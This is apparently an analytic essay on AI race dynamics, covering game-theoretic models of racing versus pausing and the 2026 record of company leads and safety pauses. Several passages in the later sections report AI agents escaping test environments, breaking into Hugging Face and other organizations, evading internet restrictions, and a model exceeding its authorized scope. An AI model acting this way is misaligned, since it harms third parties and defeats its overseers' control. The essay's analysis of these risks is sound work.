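The expected harm, (1 − π)D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it does not affect which a player would rather be. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose V is 10, I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 20. The leader expects −6 and the follower −10, so each player would rather lead, even though the leader expects a loss. If D is 200, they expect −96 and −100, and leading is still better by four. Tan calls the cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

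Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons give it less reason to strike. Waiting doesn't offer that protection in Tan's race.

Tan's argument depends on the assumption that if a player waits, the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival would wait as well, the player should compare −6 with the value of a world in which nobody has deployed anything, which might be zero or better. Tan acknowledges that his model differs in this respect from the one by Abraham and colleagues, which describes a choice made before a race begins. His describes a race already under way, in which the opponent keeps accelerating by default. The two results are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on whether a developer's restraint can still affect what its rivals do. The leadership view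 usually assumes that it can't.

Tan also considers a player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. This adds

D × (π_self − π_rival)

to the benefit of going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a player thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 70 percent, the premium is 2 when D is 20 and 20 when D is 200. The people who fear disaster most therefore have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. If both players feel this way, both hurry, and at least one of them is wrong about being the safer one.

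### When the chosen group is safer

Grace's three games don't allow for one builder being safer than another, so they leave out the main reason people give for backing a chosen group.

Suppose disaster has probability q if the chosen group leads and r if its rival leads. Racing raises the group's chance of leading from w0 to w1, but the extra hurry adds d to the risk whoever leads. Without racing, the total risk is

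w0 × q + (1 − w0) × r.

With racing, it is

w1 × q + (1 − w1) × r + d.

The total risk falls only if

(w1 − w0)(r − q) > d.

This is a more exact form of the inequality given at the start. Here w1 − w0 replaces Δp as the gain in the chance of leading, and d replaces C as the extra danger. The difference r − q already allows for the possibility that the group breaks its promises.

Suppose racing doubles the group's chance of leading from 30 to 60 percent, r is 30 percent and q is 20 percent. The risk is 27 percent without racing and 24 percent plus d with it, so racing lowers the risk only if d, the danger it adds, is less than 3 percentage points. These numbers are invented too, but the table shows how the break-even value of d changes with the assumptions.

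| Increase in the group's chance of leading | Rival 2 points more dangerous | Rival 10 points more dangerous | Rival 30 points more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.2 points | 1 point | 3 points |
| 30 points | 0.6 points | 3 points | 9 points |
| 60 points | 1.2 points | 6 points | 18 points |

Most of these figures are small because racing secures only part of the group's safety advantage. In the illustration, the group would have led 30 percent of the time without racing, and it still loses 40 percent of the time when it races. Even if racing turned certain defeat into certain victory, it could not justify adding more danger than the full safety advantage, r − q.

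The benefit can shrink further if the rival speeds up too. If the group's chance of leading then rises only to 40 percent, the break-even value falls from 3 points to 1, while the extra danger probably grows. The group may also have to cut corners to get ahead. Suppose racing gives it a 60 percent chance of leading and adds 5 points to the risk from its own system but nothing to the risk from its rival's. The average added risk is then 0.6 × 5, or 3 points, which cancels the benefit.

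If the race to the top works, Anthropic's example would lower r, so d may be small or even negative. But evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals shows only that r is greater than q.

### Safety work that helps the rival

A group that doesn't race can instead do safety work that its rivals also use. Grace explored this with a spreadsheet in which two players, Alice and Bob, each divide their effort between safety and capabilities. The more effort a player puts into capabilities relative to the other, the more likely that player is to build AGI first. Each player's system benefits from its player's own safety work and a fraction of the other's.

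She gives an example that she thinks most people would take for a good reason to race:

- An unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and another 7 percent chance of locking in mediocre values for a short time.
- The rival spends everything on capabilities and nothing on safety.
- The rival is somewhat worse for the world. It has a 5 percent chance of wasting an aligned AGI on a mediocre outcome, and a 5 percent chance of making a mediocre lock-in terrible.
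- If you move all your effort to safety, your chance of being first drops from 50 percent to zero.
- Half of your safety work also protects the rival's system.

In this model you should still spend everything on safety and let the rival win. If you race, whoever wins has done no safety work, whereas if you don't, the rival wins with a system halfway to full safety. If risk falls in proportion to safety work, not racing cuts the chance of doom from 7 percent to 3.5 percent, which Grace finds is worth much more than a 50 percent chance of winning with an unsafe system.

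Safety work can be added to the inequality. Suppose that a group that doesn't race can instead lower the risk from its rival's system by s. Racing then reduces the total risk only if

(w1 − w0)(r − q) > d + (1 − w0)s.

In the illustration, the left side is 3 points and 1 − w0 is 0.7. If safety work would lower the rival's risk from 30 percent to 25 percent, racing is the worse choice even if it adds no danger.

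In a conversation that Grace reconstructs from talking to friends, the other person objects that you don't know whether your rival will use your safety research. If the alignment tax is too high for the rival to accept, s is close to zero. Grace assumed the 50 percent figure in her example rather than measuring it. She says that this model and a second version, in which the players choose a speed and the amount of alignment is fixed, probably aren't very good.

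### How much safety a lead can buy

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how competition affects the precautions taken by several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

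Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1, which is roughly how Bessent talks about China.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

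s = μ / (e × n),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set to 1. At that value, dropping all precautions makes up for the largest possible difference in skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
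|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Halving enmity reduces the risk of disaster in every case here. Adding teams increases the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

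Surprisingly, the race in the model becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions. The model doesn't cover sharing safety methods, which could help everyone.

When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives the leader a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 0.6 gives 0.6. This supports one part of the leadership view, that a lead allows its holder to be careful. But halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, and it doesn't matter which team is in front, since all the teams have the same preferences.

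The formula also suggests that helping a chosen group that is behind could be dangerous. Suppose a rival leads the group by 0.3, with enmity of 1. If the group's supporters raise its capability by 0.3, the two become level and safety falls from 0.3 to zero. They would have to raise it by 0.6 in total to bring safety back to 0.3, with the group now in front. Helping the group might still be worthwhile if it were more careful than its rival, but Armstrong and colleagues don't include that difference in their model. Abraham and colleagues point out that the model also leaves out why teams invest in capability.

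### When two countries would pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, ask when a country would choose to pause out of self-interest. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Most of the authors are at the university KU Leuven, and two of the seven also work with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

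In their model, two countries each decide whether to race or to pause. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The results depend on four quantities:

- the capability gap, or how far one country is ahead
- the winner's advantage, W, which ranges from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes all
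- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured in multiples of the benefit of winning safely
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes it less certain that the country ahead will win.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible regimes. Both countries pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, so they may both pause or both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it.

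The country behind will join a pause if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1.

Here s = 0.85 is the safety of a country that races, B = (1 − s)/σ, and P is the leader's chance of winning when both countries do the same thing. The leader's condition has 1 − P in place of P. Similar formulas give the cost at which each country would pause even if the other raced.

The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (W = 1 and σ = 0.1). Each entry is the range of C that produces the regime.

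| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

If both governments think a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a safe win would be good, they pause in all three rows, even though the winner takes everything. If they think it would be only as bad as a safe win would be good, they race in all three. A pause is easier when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller or when it is less certain who would win. For two equal countries, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces how bad a catastrophe must be for a joint pause to be stable, from 1.6 to 0.8.

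The optimistic results depend partly on how Roussel and colleagues define a pause. In their formulas, if both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, it is certain to be safe, and the leader keeps the same chance of getting it. This is a general slowdown that also solves the safety problem, so a leader would unsurprisingly like it. A pause that only gave the countries more time, or that let the country behind catch up, would be worth less to the leader.

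Roussel and colleagues also chose the 15 percent risk themselves, although Aditya Sinha, discussing the preprint in The New Indian Express, calls it a survey median. They give a median of around 5 percent for extinction and used 15 percent to cover a wider range of catastrophes. With a 5 percent risk, two equal countries would need to put the cost at about 2.9 instead of 1.6 before a joint pause was stable.

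Sinha calls Amodei's September essay "a Subversion document" because it assumes that China won't stop and relies on export controls to keep it behind. He argues that in the model, Subversion ends when the country that is behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. He is right that chip controls don't make that country more willing to pause. A wider gap makes it less willing, because it would probably lose anyway and gives up less by taking the risk.

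But the formulas also show why a leader might want the controls. If the leader pauses and the country behind races, the racer wins 38 percent of the time when the gap is 0.2, but 3 percent when it is 0.5. With a large enough lead, the leader could pause safely without persuading anyone else to do the same, which is what supporters of a rivals-only slowdown hope for. The model can't show whether anyone actually has a lead that large.

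Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that either Washington or Beijing thinks the harm, C in the model, is great enough to justify stopping. Trump's remark that the danger is a hoax suggests that he sees C as close to zero. The model also uses the same value of C for both countries, and Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs among its omissions.

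The model also doesn't test whether one country deserves to lead, because both are equally dangerous when they race. In the earlier inequality, r − q is therefore zero, so racing can't reduce the risk of disaster, and countries race to win the prize instead.

### When control of the future is worth the risk

Some people would race even if it made disaster more likely, because they care about who controls the future if humanity survives. In Grace's reconstructed conversation, the friend accepts that racing will very probably lead to death, and that any survivors will probably waste most of the future's potential. The friend still wants to race because, in the unlikely event that humanity survives, so much would depend on who was in control.

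The size of the future cancels out when comparing the risks of racing and not racing. A huge future magnifies even a small difference in who is in charge, but it magnifies the loss from extinction by the same factor. The comparison depends on the value of the rival's future as a fraction of the group's, which was v in the calculation about China.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent whoever leads, and racing raises the group's chance of leading from 30 to 60 percent. Suppose also that the best possible future scores 100 and disaster scores 0. If the group's future would score 100 and its rival's 99, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a quarter of a percentage point to the risk. If the group's future would score 2 and its rival's 1, racing is worthwhile even if it adds nearly 15 percentage points. The group's future is better by one point in both cases, but in the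 second case that makes it twice as good as its rival's.

So a small difference between the two groups can justify large risks, but only if the future is likely to go badly under either. Someone who expects the chosen group to create a wonderful future can justify such risks only by believing that the rival's future would be much worse. Grace doubts that it would be, and suggests that any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal would have a similar chance of creating something close to a utopia. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mostly agrees about the long term, but expects the winner's political enemies to fare very badly at first, and those enemies may be the ones deciding whether to race.

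The same discussion raises a more personal motive. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure aging might gain a great deal by getting it quickly, which makes W larger for that person and a pause less attractive. According to the post, government officials probably don't consider this, but the heads of AI companies might. Most other people can't win the race, and one reply on LessWrong pointed out that every outcome leaves them at the mercy of either the winner or the AI.

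## How large are leads, and have leaders used them to slow down?

Leads between AI companies last from a few weeks to a few months, and most plans for using a lead to do safety work need more time than that. In game models, by contrast, the modeler chooses the size of the lead.

### Leads between companies

The research organization Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model has led for as long since, according to a comparison Epoch AI announced on July 8 in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median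 model has kept it for about seven weeks.

A company can keep its lead after its top model is surpassed, because the new top model is often its own. GPT-5.4 Pro led for seven weeks in the spring of 2026 until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic took another five weeks to pass GPT-5.4 Pro. The table shows how long companies' leads lasted, based on scores and release dates from Epoch AI.

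| Leading model | Score | First match from another company | Score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 7, 2025) | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 18, 2025) | 153.4 | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 18, 2025) | 153.4 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, December 11, 2025) | 153.8 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, December 11, 2025) | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 5, 2026) | 155.6 | 8 weeks |
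| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, March 5, 2026) | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, May 28, 2026) | 158.3 | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI, April 23, 2026) | 161.3 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 9, 2026), almost level | 161.0 | About 7 weeks |

Amodei gave a similar estimate in November 2026. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he wrote that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that American models are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. None of the leads in the table would have covered the four-month pause in the earlier example.

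The figures are approximate. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a range of 158 to 170 and Claude Fable 5 a range of 158 to 169, so it is unclear which is better. An index of released models also misses any lead a company holds through an unreleased model, as Anthropic did for several months in 2026.

### Leads over open and Chinese models

An open-weight model is a model that anyone can download and run. The strongest ones come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so the gap between open and closed models is also a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI has measured the open-closed gap, and so have two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026.

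| Comparison | Source | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, overall, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber skills | CAISI | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and the best closed models, cyber skills | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and the best closed models, cyber skills, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
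| Chinese and American models, overall, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI had earlier found open models 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks, which suggests they are catching up. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an overall gap of about three months in October 2025, which had grown to four by May 2026. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Public tests may also understate the gap, because followers can train their models to do well on them.

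A single measurement can give two different leads. The overall gap of four months corresponds to eight points on the index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take almost seven months. The four-month lead is how long ago closed models were where open models are now. The seven-month lead is closer to what a leader planning a pause needs to know, because it is a guess at how long open models will take to reach today's best score.

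When a model is good at attacking computers, this gap is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download a similar one. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A company that finds such abilities in its own model can delay the danger by withholding the model, but only until others catch up.

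### What companies held back in 2026

A company that delays a release loses customers and revenue, but it can still use the model for research. Its lead in capability may even grow, because competitors can't copy a model they have never used. Delaying a release and delaying training are both forms of restraint, but only delaying training clearly uses up a lead, because the company gives up some capability.

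The table lists the main cases from 2026.

| Restraint | Duration | Stated reason | Cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | The model could find and exploit hidden software flaws | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Early use by outside partners, and the June release |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until August 28 | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | No figure | The break-in, but not the pause |
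| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | From September, with no end date | An agent in training had evaded internet restrictions | No figure | Very little |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | From September 28, with no new release date | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Sales of a model close to release | That the model did not come out |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Stronger security and alignment | Up to six weeks of progress, partly recovered | A disclosure to investors, but not the dates |

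### The four months that Anthropic held back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos, a model it had not released, had learned to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave selected partners early access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before the public release.

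The delay seems to have done some good. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the release of Mythos. Disclosures are only a rough measure of the delay's benefit, since other AI models may have found some of these flaws and some may not have been repaired. But an unauthorized group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches.

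Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. The dates make this plausible. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos, and AISI says both models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the model scored level with OpenAI's best.

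This episode is the best evidence in the record that a company will give up an advantage for the sake of safety. Anthropic had something its rivals lacked, nobody forced it to wait, and a competitor caught up during the delay. But the advantage it gave up was mostly a lead in the market. Anthropic could use the model in its own work throughout the delay, so the episode doesn't show that it would stop making its models more capable.

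### Pauses that followed an incident

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 had a different cause. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios, Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for good results. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. Altman's remark in July and the August announcement may refer to the same pause.

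A second pause began in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced it to an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it first had to be confident in additional safeguards.

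Anthropic has also paused some work after incidents. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during security tests. In August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted its external cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses are weak evidence about what a company would do with a lead. A company whose system is attacking strangers has legal and commercial reasons to stop it, whatever it thinks about the long-term danger of AI. More generally, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that outsiders can't easily see. Still, the pauses show that a leading company can interrupt training at short notice, which is useful to know when designing a slowdown.

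GPT-6.1 Astra is a less clear-cut case. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI halted the rollout on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI acted on internal tests before the public had the model, which is closer to what a careful developer is supposed to do than the earlier pauses were. But the halt came after two months of incidents, when releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been especially hard to defend.

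### When Anthropic's policy requires a pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. A rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it has a lead, it is supposed to delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or has used up the lead.

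Anthropic's reasoning is the usual objection to a one-sided slowdown, that careful developers would stop while reckless ones carried on. The new rule follows fairly directly from the idea of using a lead to slow down, since a company can only do that if it has a lead.

Transformer's article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) is more pessimistic. Critics of voluntary safety policies argue that these policies mostly commit companies to collecting information about risks, which doesn't stop them from training more powerful models. Even a company with a lead may be losing billions in market value while it waits, and will be tempted to accept the cheapest fix that lets it resume.

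Judging by the measured leads, the condition looks hard to meet. Every lead in the first table belonged to OpenAI or Google and lasted between 3 and 15 weeks. If 12 weeks is not a significant lead, Anthropic may hardly ever have one. Anthropic also decides what counts as significant. The policy requires the least caution when the race is closest, which is when the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts that companies will take the fewest safety precautions.

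The change is easier to defend on grounds of honesty. If a company would never stop while its rivals carried on, it is better for the company to admit this so that others can plan for it. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Tech Trenches dismissed an Anthropic pledge from that time, which applied only if every rival did the same. It said the pledge "never has to be kept" because some rival would always refuse.

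Later that year Anthropic did more than its policy seems to have required. Amodei announced the delay in pretraining in the same essay where he described the leading American companies as only a few months apart. So either he considered a few months a significant lead, or Anthropic slowed down without one.

### Six weeks that nobody else can check

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei said that neither a safety or security incident nor a credible concern that one had happened prompted the decision. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal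 systems.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where companies are so close together. But he acknowledged that continuing smaller-scale research will recover part of the lost time, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes him as saying that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one model while it continued testing.

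Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. A six-week delay would not show up in test results either, because at 14 points a year it amounts to about 1.6 points, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

Some outside evidence suggests that the delay is real. On October 26, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft. A company can face legal penalties for lying in an S-1, and even Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

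Tech Trenches assumes that the S-1 and the November essay describe the same delay. That seems likely, although the wording in the S-1 would also fit an earlier delay. If there was only one, Anthropic first presented it to investors as a business risk and then, after listing its shares, to everyone else as an act of responsibility. The descriptions are compatible, since a sacrifice for safety is by definition a cost. Anthropic itself warned in the S-1 that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

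The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day because the shares were joining a major stock index. Tech Trenches admits it can't separate the two effects.

Anthropic introduced a second restraint. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. The restriction addresses the weakness in the Mythos case, where the company could keep using a model it had not released. But the same research can often serve both safety and capability, and Amodei did not say that anyone outside the company would check which jobs used the new model.

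Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators he proposed in September. They could in principle confirm when a training run started and what the company did during the 14 days. If they published their findings, that would answer most of this objection.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the model, at its highest thinking level, scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is a different index from Epoch's. That put it third, just behind larger and slower models. Google charges $3 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and $15 per million output tokens. It offered the model immediately to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, and described the model's safeguards against cyber and biological misuse as comparable to those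 of Carbon, its larger model.

Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, and replaced a model introduced only on October 1. So Google was not slowing its releases. But the same article reports that Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, found only a small improvement over Carbon, at a cost per task about 17 percent lower. Neon is mainly a faster and cheaper model, and Google must have trained it before Amodei announced his delay. Any advantage Google gained from the delay would appear only in 2027, when Anthropic's next model comes out later than planned.

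A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman responded by calling for flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. They wanted the whole industry to agree on safety rules because otherwise a cautious company would lose out to competitors who ignored the risks. Tech Trenches points out that they didn't specify a numerical limit, a timetable or a body to enforce the limits.

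Anthropic had behaved much like Google when OpenAI was the company slowing down. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic may not have known about the pause when it released Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 may have been nearly ready too. But so far, at least one major competitor has kept releasing models during each of these slowdowns.

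More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international way to slow AI. They acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down alone for six weeks, but no company has yet tried six months.

### Have safety-minded companies sped up the field?

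Anthropic and OpenAI may have sped up AI development by more than they have delayed it. If a safety-minded company brings advanced AI forward by a year through competition, a six-week delay recovers only a small part of that year. The extra danger from speeding up the whole field is the term C in the first section's inequality.

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, whose founders wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. Rivals took about a year to catch up with GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

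That seems to show a company founded partly for safety more than doubling the speed of progress. But others caught up quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model by January 2025, and Google passed OpenAI's o1 at the end of March. These dates fit two explanations. Several companies may already have been close to the same idea, in which case OpenAI brought it forward by only a few months. Or perhaps they moved so fast because OpenAI had shown that it worked, and would otherwise have taken years.

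Anthropic's direct effect looks smaller. Critics point to Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's long lead and, as an earlier section described, seemed to break an informal promise not to push the frontier. A rough test is to remove every Anthropic model from the index and see how much later the best score would have reached each level. From the release of o1 in December 2024 to June 2026, it would not have been delayed at all, because no released Anthropic model held the highest score outright for even a day. Claude Opus 4.6 would have done so on February 5, 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day, and it scored 0.3 points higher.

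The same test suggests a larger effect for OpenAI. Without its models, the best released score would have reached GPT-5's level about 15 weeks later, and GPT-5.4 Pro's level about 12 weeks later.

This calculation leaves out the critics' main worry, which is how companies change one another's behavior. It assumes that OpenAI and Google would have released the same models on the same dates if Anthropic had never existed. The timing of the two releases on February 5 may have been a coincidence, or OpenAI may have hurried to avoid losing the record. If it did hurry, Anthropic sped up the field even though its own model never led.

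Critics also cite the money Anthropic has raised. It took in $81 billion when it went public on November 19, which KTVU calls the largest initial public offering on record. How much this accelerates AI depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. If investors would have bought shares in another AI company, Anthropic has mostly changed who spends the money, and it may be better for a careful company to have it. If they would have invested outside AI, the field now has more to spend on chips and researchers.

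METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to the summary in Tech Trenches, about 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A company that speeds up its own progress this much by using AI puts more pressure on its rivals, whatever its reasons for racing.

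A defender of Anthropic might say that it has done little harm by competing because the other companies would have moved just as fast without it. But if its rivals pay so little attention to its speed, they probably won't slow down when it does, and a six-week delay changes little outside Anthropic. By the same reasoning, a critic who thinks Anthropic has hurried everyone else should expect its delays to relieve some of the pressure.

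However, a safety-minded company may slow its competitors less by pausing than it speeds them up by competing. A company that sees a competitor pull ahead has to respond or lose customers. If the competitor slows down, the company can relax, but it can also try to get in front. If most companies try to get in front, a pause barely slows the field.

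## Why should anyone trust the group that is chosen?

A company that tries to get ahead while a careful rival pauses will usually think that it is careful too. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. At most one of these companies can be first, but they can all use the same reasoning to justify racing. Philosophers would call this a symmetry objection, meaning that a group can't rely on an argument that its rivals could use just as well.

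### Three developers that each rate themselves safest

Suppose there are three equally capable developers, and each believes the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it leads and 30 percent if one of the others does. A developer that races alone raises its chance of leading from a third to 60 percent. If only the other two race, its chance falls to 10 percent. Each developer that races also adds 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, whichever one leads. The table shows the situation from one developer's point of view.

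| Who races | Its chance of leading | Chance of catastrophe, by its own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 33% | 23.3% |
| Only this developer | 60% | 21.0% |
| Only the other two | 10% | 34.0% |
| All three | 33% | 32.3% |

Racing seems to each of the three to make the world safer, whatever the others do. So all three race, and each considers the result 9 points more dangerous than if nobody had raced, even though they all mean well and take the danger seriously.

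At most one of the three developers is right to think it is the safest, and even that one may be wrong to race. Suppose the true risks are 20, 25 and 30 percent. The safest developer is then 7.5 points better than the average of its rivals, not 20 points better as it had believed. If it races alone and its extra chance of leading comes equally from both rivals, it removes 2 points of risk and adds 3, so the total risk rises by 1 point.

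A group's confidence in itself is weak evidence that it should be trusted, because its rivals are confident too. Some developers may still be less dangerous than others, just as one surgeon may be better than another even though both recommend themselves. Anyone choosing between developers needs evidence that a careless group would find hard to produce.

### The unilateralist's curse

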